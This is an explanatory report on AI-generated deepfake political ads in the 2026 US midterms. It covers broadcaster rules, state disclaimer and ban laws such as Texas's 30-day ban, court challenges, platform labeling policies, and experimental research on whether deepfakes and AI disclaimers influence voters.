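Federal law limits what broadcasters can do about a deepfake. Under section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that sells time to a candidate may not censor the candidate's ad. To qualify, the ad must include the candidate's own voice or picture, and the spoken approval of the message normally meets this requirement. If Paxton had bought airtime for his Bible ad, a Texas station would have had to show it unchanged, even if the manager knew it altered Talarico's words. Because stations can't censor these ads, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that nobody can sue a station for defamation over them.

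Outside groups have no such protection. A station can reject a super PAC's ad or insist on a disclaimer, and it risks a defamation suit if it knowingly airs a false claim. Lawyers for a candidate under attack therefore often write to stations as well as to the sponsor. A super PAC paid for the hotel ad about Thomas Massie, so the Kentucky stations that apparently ran it could have rejected it.

Broadcasters probably had the legal power to require disclaimers on most of the AI-generated ads they aired. They had little commercial reason to do so, since outside groups pay more than candidates for the same slots.

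### Two main kinds of state law

*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), sorts the state laws into three categories. The most common requires an AI disclaimer that people can clearly see or hear, as in New Mexico and Mississippi. Others, such as those in Texas and Maryland, ban realistic fakes intended to deceive voters, sometimes only near an election. Laws in the third category let people sue over the use of their face or voice without permission. Most of these weren't written for campaigns, but a candidate in Montana or Virginia could use one against a deepfake.

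In most states, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor to have it taken down, but in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties vary by state, from small fines to prison.

Many of the laws also depend on the sponsor's intent. FiftyPlusOne gives the example of Spencer Pratt, who shared unlabeled AI-generated videos during his campaign for mayor of Los Angeles. California's disclosure requirement would not apply to the videos unless he meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

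Counts of states with laws on AI in political ads ranged from 26 to more than 30 during 2026. In June, FiftyPlusOne reported that at least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. At the end of that month, Wiley Rein counted more than 30 states with any law on AI-generated media that applies to political advertising, a broader definition that includes the laws on faces and voices. In October, Greenwood put the number of states that require "some sort of disclaimer" at 30.

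These counts disagree less than they appear to. States were still passing laws, so an earlier count would be lower, and the totals also depend on which laws are included. Excluding Texas and Maryland, which have bans, and Hawaii, whose law a court struck down, would reduce 29 to 26. Greenwood's 30 probably includes some states with bans, in which case fewer than 30 required a disclaimer.

### Texas's 30-day ban

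In 2019, Texas passed the country's first law against deepfakes in campaigns. The state's *Election Code* makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" meant to hurt a candidate or sway the result and then have it released in the last 30 days before an election. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, and its maker must have intended to deceive. The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

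The ban doesn't cover still pictures or audio, so an imitated voice on the radio would be legal on the morning of the election. It also doesn't cover people who share a deepfake that someone else created. A disclaimer makes an intent to deceive harder to prove, though it is not a complete defense.

The largest omission is federal races. The ban is in Title 15 of the code, and section 251.006 excludes candidates for federal office from that title. *Why so many Texas campaign ads use AI despite deepfake ban* (Yu, 2026), in the Houston Chronicle, reports that the law therefore doesn't cover the US Senate race, where most of the state's AI-generated ads had appeared. Read literally, the exclusion covers only candidates, so a prosecutor might argue that the ban still applies to an outside group such as Citizens for Sanity. But no such case is known, and federal law also overrides many state rules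 on federal campaigns.

The ban therefore did not cover the Citizens for Sanity ads in June, both because they concerned a Senate race and because they came out almost five months before the election. Tuquero mentioned only the timing. In late October, the summary of KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) also described deepfakes as legal in Texas except in the last 30 days before an election. A listener could have concluded that deepfakes of Talarico had become illegal on 4 October, when that period began. The ban apparently applied to none of the advertising in his race, which had reached $500 million by late October, according to *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026).

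The race for lieutenant governor was a better test because it was for a state office. Dan Patrick's campaign released a deepfake ad over the Labor Day weekend, about two months before the vote. In an affidavit filed with her police complaint of 19 September, Vikki Goodwin swore that the person in the video "appears to be me" but was not (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). Patrick's campaign took two videos down the next day, which Goodwin's spokeswoman said seemed like an admission of guilt.

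Goodwin filed her complaint 45 days before election day. She pointed instead to early voting, which began on 19 October, exactly 30 days after she filed, and to the mail ballots about to go out. Her reading suits the purpose of the law, since a deepfake can influence anyone who has not yet voted. But the code refers to "an election", which ordinarily means election day. It is also unclear whether leaving an old video online during the last 30 days counts as publishing it then. Patrick avoided that question by deleting the posts.

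No prosecution under the ban is known from October, either over Goodwin's complaint or over anything else.

Texas lawmakers had tried to strengthen the law in 2025. House Bill 366, sponsored by Republican Dade Phelan, would have required officeholders, candidates and political committees that spent more than $100 on political advertising to disclose altered media in their ads, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The state's ethics commission would have set the size, font and color of the notice. Another bill would have deleted the words "within 30 days of an election" from the existing ban.

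Phelan's bill passed the House but was never assigned to a committee in the Senate, over which Patrick presides, the Dallas Observer reported. The Senate had, however, unanimously passed its own deepfake bill that March, according to The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025), and that bill died in the House.

### Free-speech challenges

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and false statements don't automatically lose that protection. A state that restricts political speech because of its content usually has to show a compelling reason and that the law goes no further than necessary. Courts have tended to accept that preventing the deception of voters is a good reason, but they have ruled against the laws because they covered too much.

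California's law banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote. It allowed parody, but only with a label at least as large as the biggest text on the screen. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, objected that such a label would fill his video. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The judge also threw out a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A separate California law that requires political committees to label AI-generated ads was not part of the case.

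A federal judge also struck down Hawaii's law, after the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged it. Wiley Rein attributes the California and Hawaii decisions to the laws' lack of an exemption for satire. In 2025, a federal appeals court refused on procedural grounds to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional.

Texas's ban has not had such a test, but another clause in the same section of the code has. That clause made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message. Prosecutors used it against John Stafford, a Democratic activist who had sent texts that appeared to come from Republican or conservative campaigns. According to FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, he wanted to expose the political leanings of candidates in nonpartisan local races. In 2023 a state appeals court held that the clause was too broad because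 it could also punish satire and anonymous speech, according to The National Law Review (2024). The state's highest criminal court later agreed.

The deepfake ban shares some of the clause's wording, including the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. But it is narrower, applying only to videos intended to deceive and only for 30 days. Those limits make the ban easy to avoid, but they would also help the state defend it in court. Removing the 30-day limit would make the ban more useful to candidates but easier to challenge in court.

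Supporters of regulation argue that voters can't weigh a claim properly if they mistakenly think a candidate is making it, and that a deepfake released in the last days of a campaign may not be corrected in time. Phelan, who told Yu that he gets duped himself, thinks a deepfake will eventually decide an election. Opponents reply that candidates can answer a false ad with one of their own and that people can already sue for defamation. They also doubt that officials should decide which political jokes are deceptive, and FIRE argues that Texans shouldn't need a lawyer to know whether they can post a meme.

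Disclaimers are easier to defend in court than bans because the ad can still run. The Supreme Court has long allowed laws that require ads to name their sponsors. But an AI notice describes the ad's content, and one large enough for everyone to see can spoil a joke, as Kohls complained.

An exemption for satire would answer the judges' main objection, but it would also give sponsors an easy defense, like the one Patrick and Blakeman used. Even without that defense, some deepfakes might be protected. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought the NRSC's video of Talarico was legal because the posts Talarico appeared to read were real.

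### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal action also threatened the state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed the measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for Congress to replace them with a national standard. The order's list of subjects to leave to the states included child safety but not election ads.

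An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed a national standard by the election. The state rules on political ads therefore still applied in the midterms, except where courts had blocked them.

### What the platforms required

Google and Meta have their own disclosure rules for political ads, which apply even in states without a disclosure law. Google requires election advertisers to say when an ad contains synthetic material that realistically depicts people or events. The advertiser ticks a box, and Google adds a label in some formats, while in others the advertiser has to supply a notice. Meta requires disclosure of realistic images, video or audio that depict a real person saying or doing something they didn't, a person who doesn't exist, or an event that didn't happen. Neither company requires a label for trivial edits such as color correction.

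X's rules are looser. It has a general policy against deceptive synthetic media that may cause harm, and it lets users attach explanatory "community notes" to posts. The NRSC's Talarico video got a note saying it was a deepfake with real past statements, according to The Dallas Express. An "experimental AI contributor" had proposed the note.

Streaming services had no common rule. The ban on censoring candidates' ads doesn't apply to them, so each could refuse political advertising or set its own conditions. YouTube follows Google's rules even when people watch it on a television.

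Platforms display their own AI labels next to or over a video, usually because the advertiser has declared that the ad uses AI. The label is lost when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, whereas a disclaimer in the picture remains unless someone crops it out. The Wesleyan percentages appear to cover only disclaimers within the ads, so an ad with only a Facebook label would count as having no disclaimer.

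Colorado and Washington require a label that people can see or hear, and another in the video's metadata, the information stored in the file. Viewers wouldn't notice the metadata label, but a platform's software could read it and add a visible one, unless someone had stripped the metadata first.

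## Whether the ads influenced voters

James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won the Texas Senate race. Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI-generated ads, lost many races across the country. In late November, NPR judged that the ads had not swayed voters.

Two California candidates promoted with AI-generated content also lost. One ad showed Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, as a gladiator in front of a crowd that included his rival Xavier Becerra. Becerra won the election (Amos, *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising*, 2026). AI videos portrayed Spencer Pratt as Batman in the race for mayor of Los Angeles. He lost the June primary, and two Democrats advanced to the runoff.

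AI-generated videos with millions of views may have helped Pratt, a Republican, come close to reaching the runoff in heavily Democratic Los Angeles. Although Washington Monthly (2026) joked that natural intelligence might still have an advantage over the artificial kind, it reported that he had seemed likely to reach the runoff a week earlier. It also reported that most of the videos came from people outside his campaign.

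### Why the results are weak evidence

Judging the ads from the results requires knowing how the same candidates would have done without them. If a Republican would have lost by four points with only conventional ads but lost by three with AI-generated ones, the ads helped without changing the outcome. Likewise, Talarico could have won even if the deepfakes cost him votes.

The national mood also distorts the comparison. Voters turned against the Republicans in 2026, so most of the candidates these ads supported were likely to lose with or without them. The same ads would have looked effective in a good Republican year.

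Primary results are also weak evidence of whether the ads influenced voters. Ken Paxton and John Cornyn used AI to attack each other in the Texas Republican primary, so Paxton's win is little evidence of whether such ads work. Jasmine Crockett, whose ad ended with an enormous and apparently AI-generated crowd, lost the Democratic primary to Talarico, but probably not because of the crowd.

Comparing races with many AI-generated ads to races with few wouldn't show whether the ads influenced voters. Sponsors spend most where a race is close or their candidate is struggling, so heavy use of AI-generated ads could coincide with bad results without causing them.

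Any effect would also be hard to detect because AI-generated ads made up less than 3% of political ad spending. If all of one side's advertising in a race moved the margin by two points, and AI-generated ads accounted for 3% of that effect, they would have moved the margin by 0.06 points, or 3,000 votes in a race with five million voters. If using AI made those ads twice as effective, they would add another 3,000 votes. The effect could be larger in races where sponsors relied heavily on AI, but it would still be small compared with the usual error in a poll.

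AI-generated ads that failed to sway voters would be fairly normal, because conventional political ads don't change many votes either. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on whom people voted for was zero, though most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, not television. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University told Marketplace (2024) that ads have little impact on which candidate people choose but can affect turnout and fundraising.

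Researchers also disagreed about whether generative AI influenced voters in 2024. Jackson and Harper's *Promise and Peril* (2025) concluded that the feared threats from generative AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections. They interviewed 20 people, including consultants, AI vendors and others in the technology industry, who could describe what campaigns did but not how voters would have behaved without generative AI.

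*Don't Panic Yet* gives more general reasons for doubting a large effect: persuading people in large numbers is hard, messages often miss their intended audience, and voters' social and economic circumstances matter more than any AI-generated content. Brennen and colleagues thought there was too little data to say whether AI had affected the 2024 election. Much more is known about spending in 2026, but spending totals can't show how anyone voted.

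### Deepfakes compared with other kinds of persuasion

Experiments avoid these problems by showing an ad to randomly chosen people and not to others. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) describe one of the most relevant, with 5,750 American participants, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. They presented an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written headline. The video convinced nearly half of those who saw it, but the audio and the headline were about as convincing.

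This suggests that an AI-generated video of Talarico making a false statement might be no more convincing than a headline reporting that he had made it. But the deepfakes in the experiment predate the video tools of 2025, and the better ones in the midterms may have been more convincing. The experiment also measured belief in a scandal, but an ad can affect voters in other ways, such as by making a candidate look ridiculous.

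A deepfake can be about as convincing as genuine footage if nobody warns the viewer. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor playing a local official who admits in a bar that he took a bribe, then made a deepfake by swapping in another man's face. Viewers rated the official's guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Among those who received no warning, the average rating was 2.18 for the real recording and 2.14 for the deepfake.

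Many other studies measure outcomes less closely related to persuasion, such as whether people share deepfakes or find them credible. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, criticizes several that asked people whether they had ever shared a deepfake by accident. People can report only the fakes they later discovered, so this method misses the most convincing ones. Other studies in the review found that people who are better at analytical thinking are less likely to find deepfakes credible.

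Evidence on whether audiences like AI-made ads is easier to find. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by humans. But an ad can be unpleasant to watch and still damage its target, as campaigns have long known from conventional attack ads.

AI can be persuasive in an experiment that takes one sitting. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that interacting with a chatbot raised people's support for a policy by almost 13 points on a 100-point scale. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a much weaker effect from a longer test outside the laboratory. Neither study tested campaign ads, which usually last 30 seconds and can't answer questions. Still, the difference between their results is a reason not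 to use large effects measured right after an experiment to predict how people will vote.

### Viewers who know that a video is fake

Several sponsors defended their ads by saying that viewers could tell they were fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether knowing a video is fake cancels its influence. Their second experiment had 275 American participants. Some were warned only that deepfakes exist, and others that the video they were about to watch had been identified as a deepfake. A control group saw the real recording with the noise of a slot machine covering the confession.

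| Average belief in the official's guilt (−3 to +3) | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Confession hidden by noise | −0.29 | – | – |

The specific warning reduced the deepfake's influence but did not remove it. The deepfake raised belief in the official's guilt by 2.43 points over the control group when people saw no warning, and by 0.91 points when they saw the specific warning. The remaining influence was 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Because the warned group had only 34 people and the control group 48, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.05 standard deviations.

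The other two experiments had similar results. In the first, with 175 participants, people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning averaged 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. In the third, which used a different story and newer technology, 223 British participants watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Those who saw a deepfake of her, and knew from the warning that it was fake, still leaned toward believing her confession, averaging 1.04. Across the experiments, the video influenced even participants who said they believed the warning.

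The people in these videos were fictional, which may have exaggerated the effect. A participant whose only information about an invented official is a video about a bribe may treat the video as a clue to the story, even if it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Texas voters had months of other information about Talarico, so one fake clip would probably have influenced their opinion of him less.

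The warnings in the experiments were much clearer than most of those in the midterms. Participants read them before the video started, along with an explanation of what a deepfake is. The notice on the NRSC's video of Talarico was easy to miss, and most of the ads on the Wesleyan list had no notice.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a larger experiment with about 1,000 participants, also found that people can accept that a video is fake without fully discounting it. Participants watched a deepfake of a supposed witness. A warning accounted for about 18% of the variation in how fake they thought the video was, but only about 6% of the variation in how reliable they thought its information was. The warning made more difference when the researchers had described the witness as highly credible, perhaps because participants initially trusted that witness more.

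### What an AI disclaimer does to the sponsor

A disclaimer could also affect what voters think of whoever made the ad. In 2024, New York University researchers showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. Viewers found the promoted candidate less trustworthy and less appealing when the ad had a disclaimer, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

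Attack ads hurt the candidates who ran them more than the candidates they targeted. In Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, Brennen, one of the researchers, said viewers rated the attacked candidate as more trustworthy and appealing than the attacker. The penalty applied to harmless uses of AI as well as deceptive ones.

Disclaimers lowered opinions of a candidate most among participants from the candidate's own party, which Brennen told Marketplace was the opposite of what his team had expected. Participants already had such a low opinion of the other party's candidates that a disclaimer could hardly lower it. This effect on supporters could matter for an ad meant to raise money or get them to vote. It probably matters less for ads by outside groups, which voters may not blame on the candidate.

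The foundation of the AAPC, the consultants' association, ran a similar test with a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. One version used no AI, and the other had the same script but an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." Viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment, and approval fell sharply when the notice appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

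The notice alone lowered trust, even in the version made without AI. Viewers who saw it paid more attention and examined the ad more critically. Large type reduced trust, while many viewers didn't notice small type. People less familiar with technology reacted more strongly. Consultants would prefer fewer disclaimer rules, so the association had an interest in finding that disclaimers do harm, but its result agrees with the university's.

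FiftyPlusOne infers from the AAPC study that an AI-generated ad might make voters doubt a claim even when they later hear it from a more credible source. That is possible, but the study measured people's reactions while they watched an ad and did not test whether their doubts carried over to another ad.

Labels on political arguments seem to matter much less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policy. Some participants were told that AI wrote the message, others were told that a human did, and the rest saw no label. In the paper's 2025 version, the AI label changed the message's effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

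Among participants who believed the labels, messages attributed to AI were slightly less persuasive than those attributed to a human, but the 1.8-point difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The chatbot study had a similar result. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points either way. The label didn't make people like the chatbot less or feel more manipulated by it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect, but viewers of a political ad already know that the ad is trying to persuade them.

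These findings are compatible with those on campaign ads. People can accept a policy argument on its merits without caring who wrote it, but a candidate asks for voters' trust, and a notice that the candidate's ad was "manipulated" gives them a reason to withhold it. The wording probably matters too, since "manipulated" sounds worse than "created with AI".

### Whether voters punish the party

Fictional candidates have no record or loyal supporters, so a disclaimer may affect their ratings more than a real politician's. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) instead examines how deception with AI affects opinions of the parties, using three studies with more than 7,600 Americans in total.

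The first was a nationally representative survey of 1,199 people about different uses of AI in campaigns. Respondents generally disliked all of them but objected most to deception, such as deepfakes, and saw it as breaking the rules of fair campaigning. They were less critical of using AI to run a campaign's operations or reach voters.

An experiment with 4,451 people tested whether people view a party less favorably when it uses AI deceptively. It found no significant drop among the party's supporters, its opponents or independents. The researchers had expected supporters to excuse their own party and the other two groups to react more strongly. If the participants were divided evenly, each group had about 1,500 people. A sample of that size would be enough to detect a large drop, but it could easily miss a drop of a point or two on a 100-point scale.

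Deceptive uses of AI increased support for regulating it more strictly, including a complete ban on its development. People apparently blamed the technology more than the party that used it. News coverage may encourage this. The researchers analyzed 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections and found that about 64% discussed deception, while under 9% discussed the use of AI in campaign operations or voter outreach.

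By late October 2026, Democrats were presenting the Republican ads as typical of a party that doesn't care about the truth, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). The experiment casts doubt on this strategy, because it suggests that learning about the deception would not by itself have made many voters think less of the Republican Party. Talarico won after campaigning this way, but he might have won without mentioning AI. Repeating the accusation for weeks might have more effect than a single experiment did, particularly against an opponent whom voters already distrust.

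### What voters told pollsters

Polls consistently find that voters dislike AI in campaigns. In the AAPC Foundation's poll, 95% of likely voters objected to putting invented words in an opponent's mouth, and 84% objected to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice, Greenwood reports. The 84% is surprisingly high, since the candidate could have agreed to the imitation and written every word.

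The question about opponents describes a clear deception, which is easy to condemn. It doesn't cover the NRSC's video of Talarico, in which the words were mostly real, or an ad that shows a politician in an absurd scene without misquoting anyone. Support for those ads may also be low, but the 95% figure doesn't measure it.

A Marist poll conducted from 2 to 4 March 2026 found that 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Respondents were predicting what would happen in the campaign, and could have believed that such content would mislead other people but not themselves.

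Opinion of AI in general was also more negative than positive. In May, a Siena University and New York Times poll of registered voters found that 16% thought AI was "mostly good" and 35% "mostly bad", while 45% chose neither. Republicans were a little more likely than Democrats to say "mostly good" (22% to 14%).

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Of those surveyed, 76% thought it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

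This is one reason an ad can work even if poll respondents disapprove of such ads. Respondents know about the deception because the poll question describes it, but people who see the ad may not notice it. Voters who object to deepfakes can't hold one against its sponsor unless they recognize it. Even those who do may still be influenced by its message, as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants were, or may dislike the other party more than they dislike the tactic.

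Some ads may also have had a purpose other than persuading undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne speculates that Pratt's videos mainly entertained online influencers who already supported him, which can bring a candidate donations and national attention but not necessarily local votes. Jackson and Harper describe three presidential candidates in the 2024 cycle who offered voters AI chatbot versions of themselves. All three lost but got widespread news coverage.

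Sponsors paid the $187 million to place the ads, so a desire for free attention explains this spending less well than it explains cheap online videos. The sponsors may have expected the ads to persuade voters, or they may have used AI to make the kind of ad they would have run anyway.

### Distrust, rebuttals and denials of real footage

AI-generated ads could do harm even without changing any votes. Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation and less time explaining their own plans. He also worried that voters would give up on telling true from false and decide, "I'm not going to believe anything." *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that other experts shared this concern.

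*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters see a particular candidate. The experimental evidence for this is limited. *False failures, real distrust* tested a deepfake about an infrastructure failure on about 300 Americans and a similar number of Singaporeans. Americans who saw it distrusted their government 0.24 standard deviations more than those who didn't, which would make the average viewer more distrustful than about 59% of those who hadn't seen it.

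There was no such effect in Singapore, and the American result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The experiment also doesn't show how long the distrust lasts, or whether a voter who sees dozens of AI-generated ads grows more cynical or gets used to them.

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment also showed distrust of real video. Average belief in the official's guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49 when participants read an accurate, general warning about deepfakes before watching the real confession. Public campaigns that teach voters about deepfakes could therefore make them doubt real videos too, although the same warning reduced the effect of the fake confession much more.

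Talarico's warehouse ad, Vikki Goodwin's police complaint and Rebecca Cooke's cease-and-desist order are examples of candidates losing time to rebuttals, but there are no measurements of how much. Candidates have always had to answer attacks, so only the extra time AI adds is relevant. That may be small when a candidate can turn the reply into an attack, as Talarico did.

Politicians have already dismissed real footage as fake. In 2025, Donald Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, although his team had already indicated that it was real. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video, cites the incident.

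Researchers call the benefit that politicians get from dismissing real scandals as misinformation the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal involving a politician, and some were then shown the politician calling the story misinformation. The denial won back some support among those who had read about the scandal, but it largely failed among those who had watched the video.

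Politicians may find it easier in future to discredit real videos by calling them fake. The researchers collected their data before realistic AI video became widely available, when a recording of a politician was unlikely to be fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that partisanship strongly affected how well people recognized real videos as real, but not how well they spotted deepfakes. Some supporters of a politician caught on camera in 2026 may therefore be ready to call the recording a fake.
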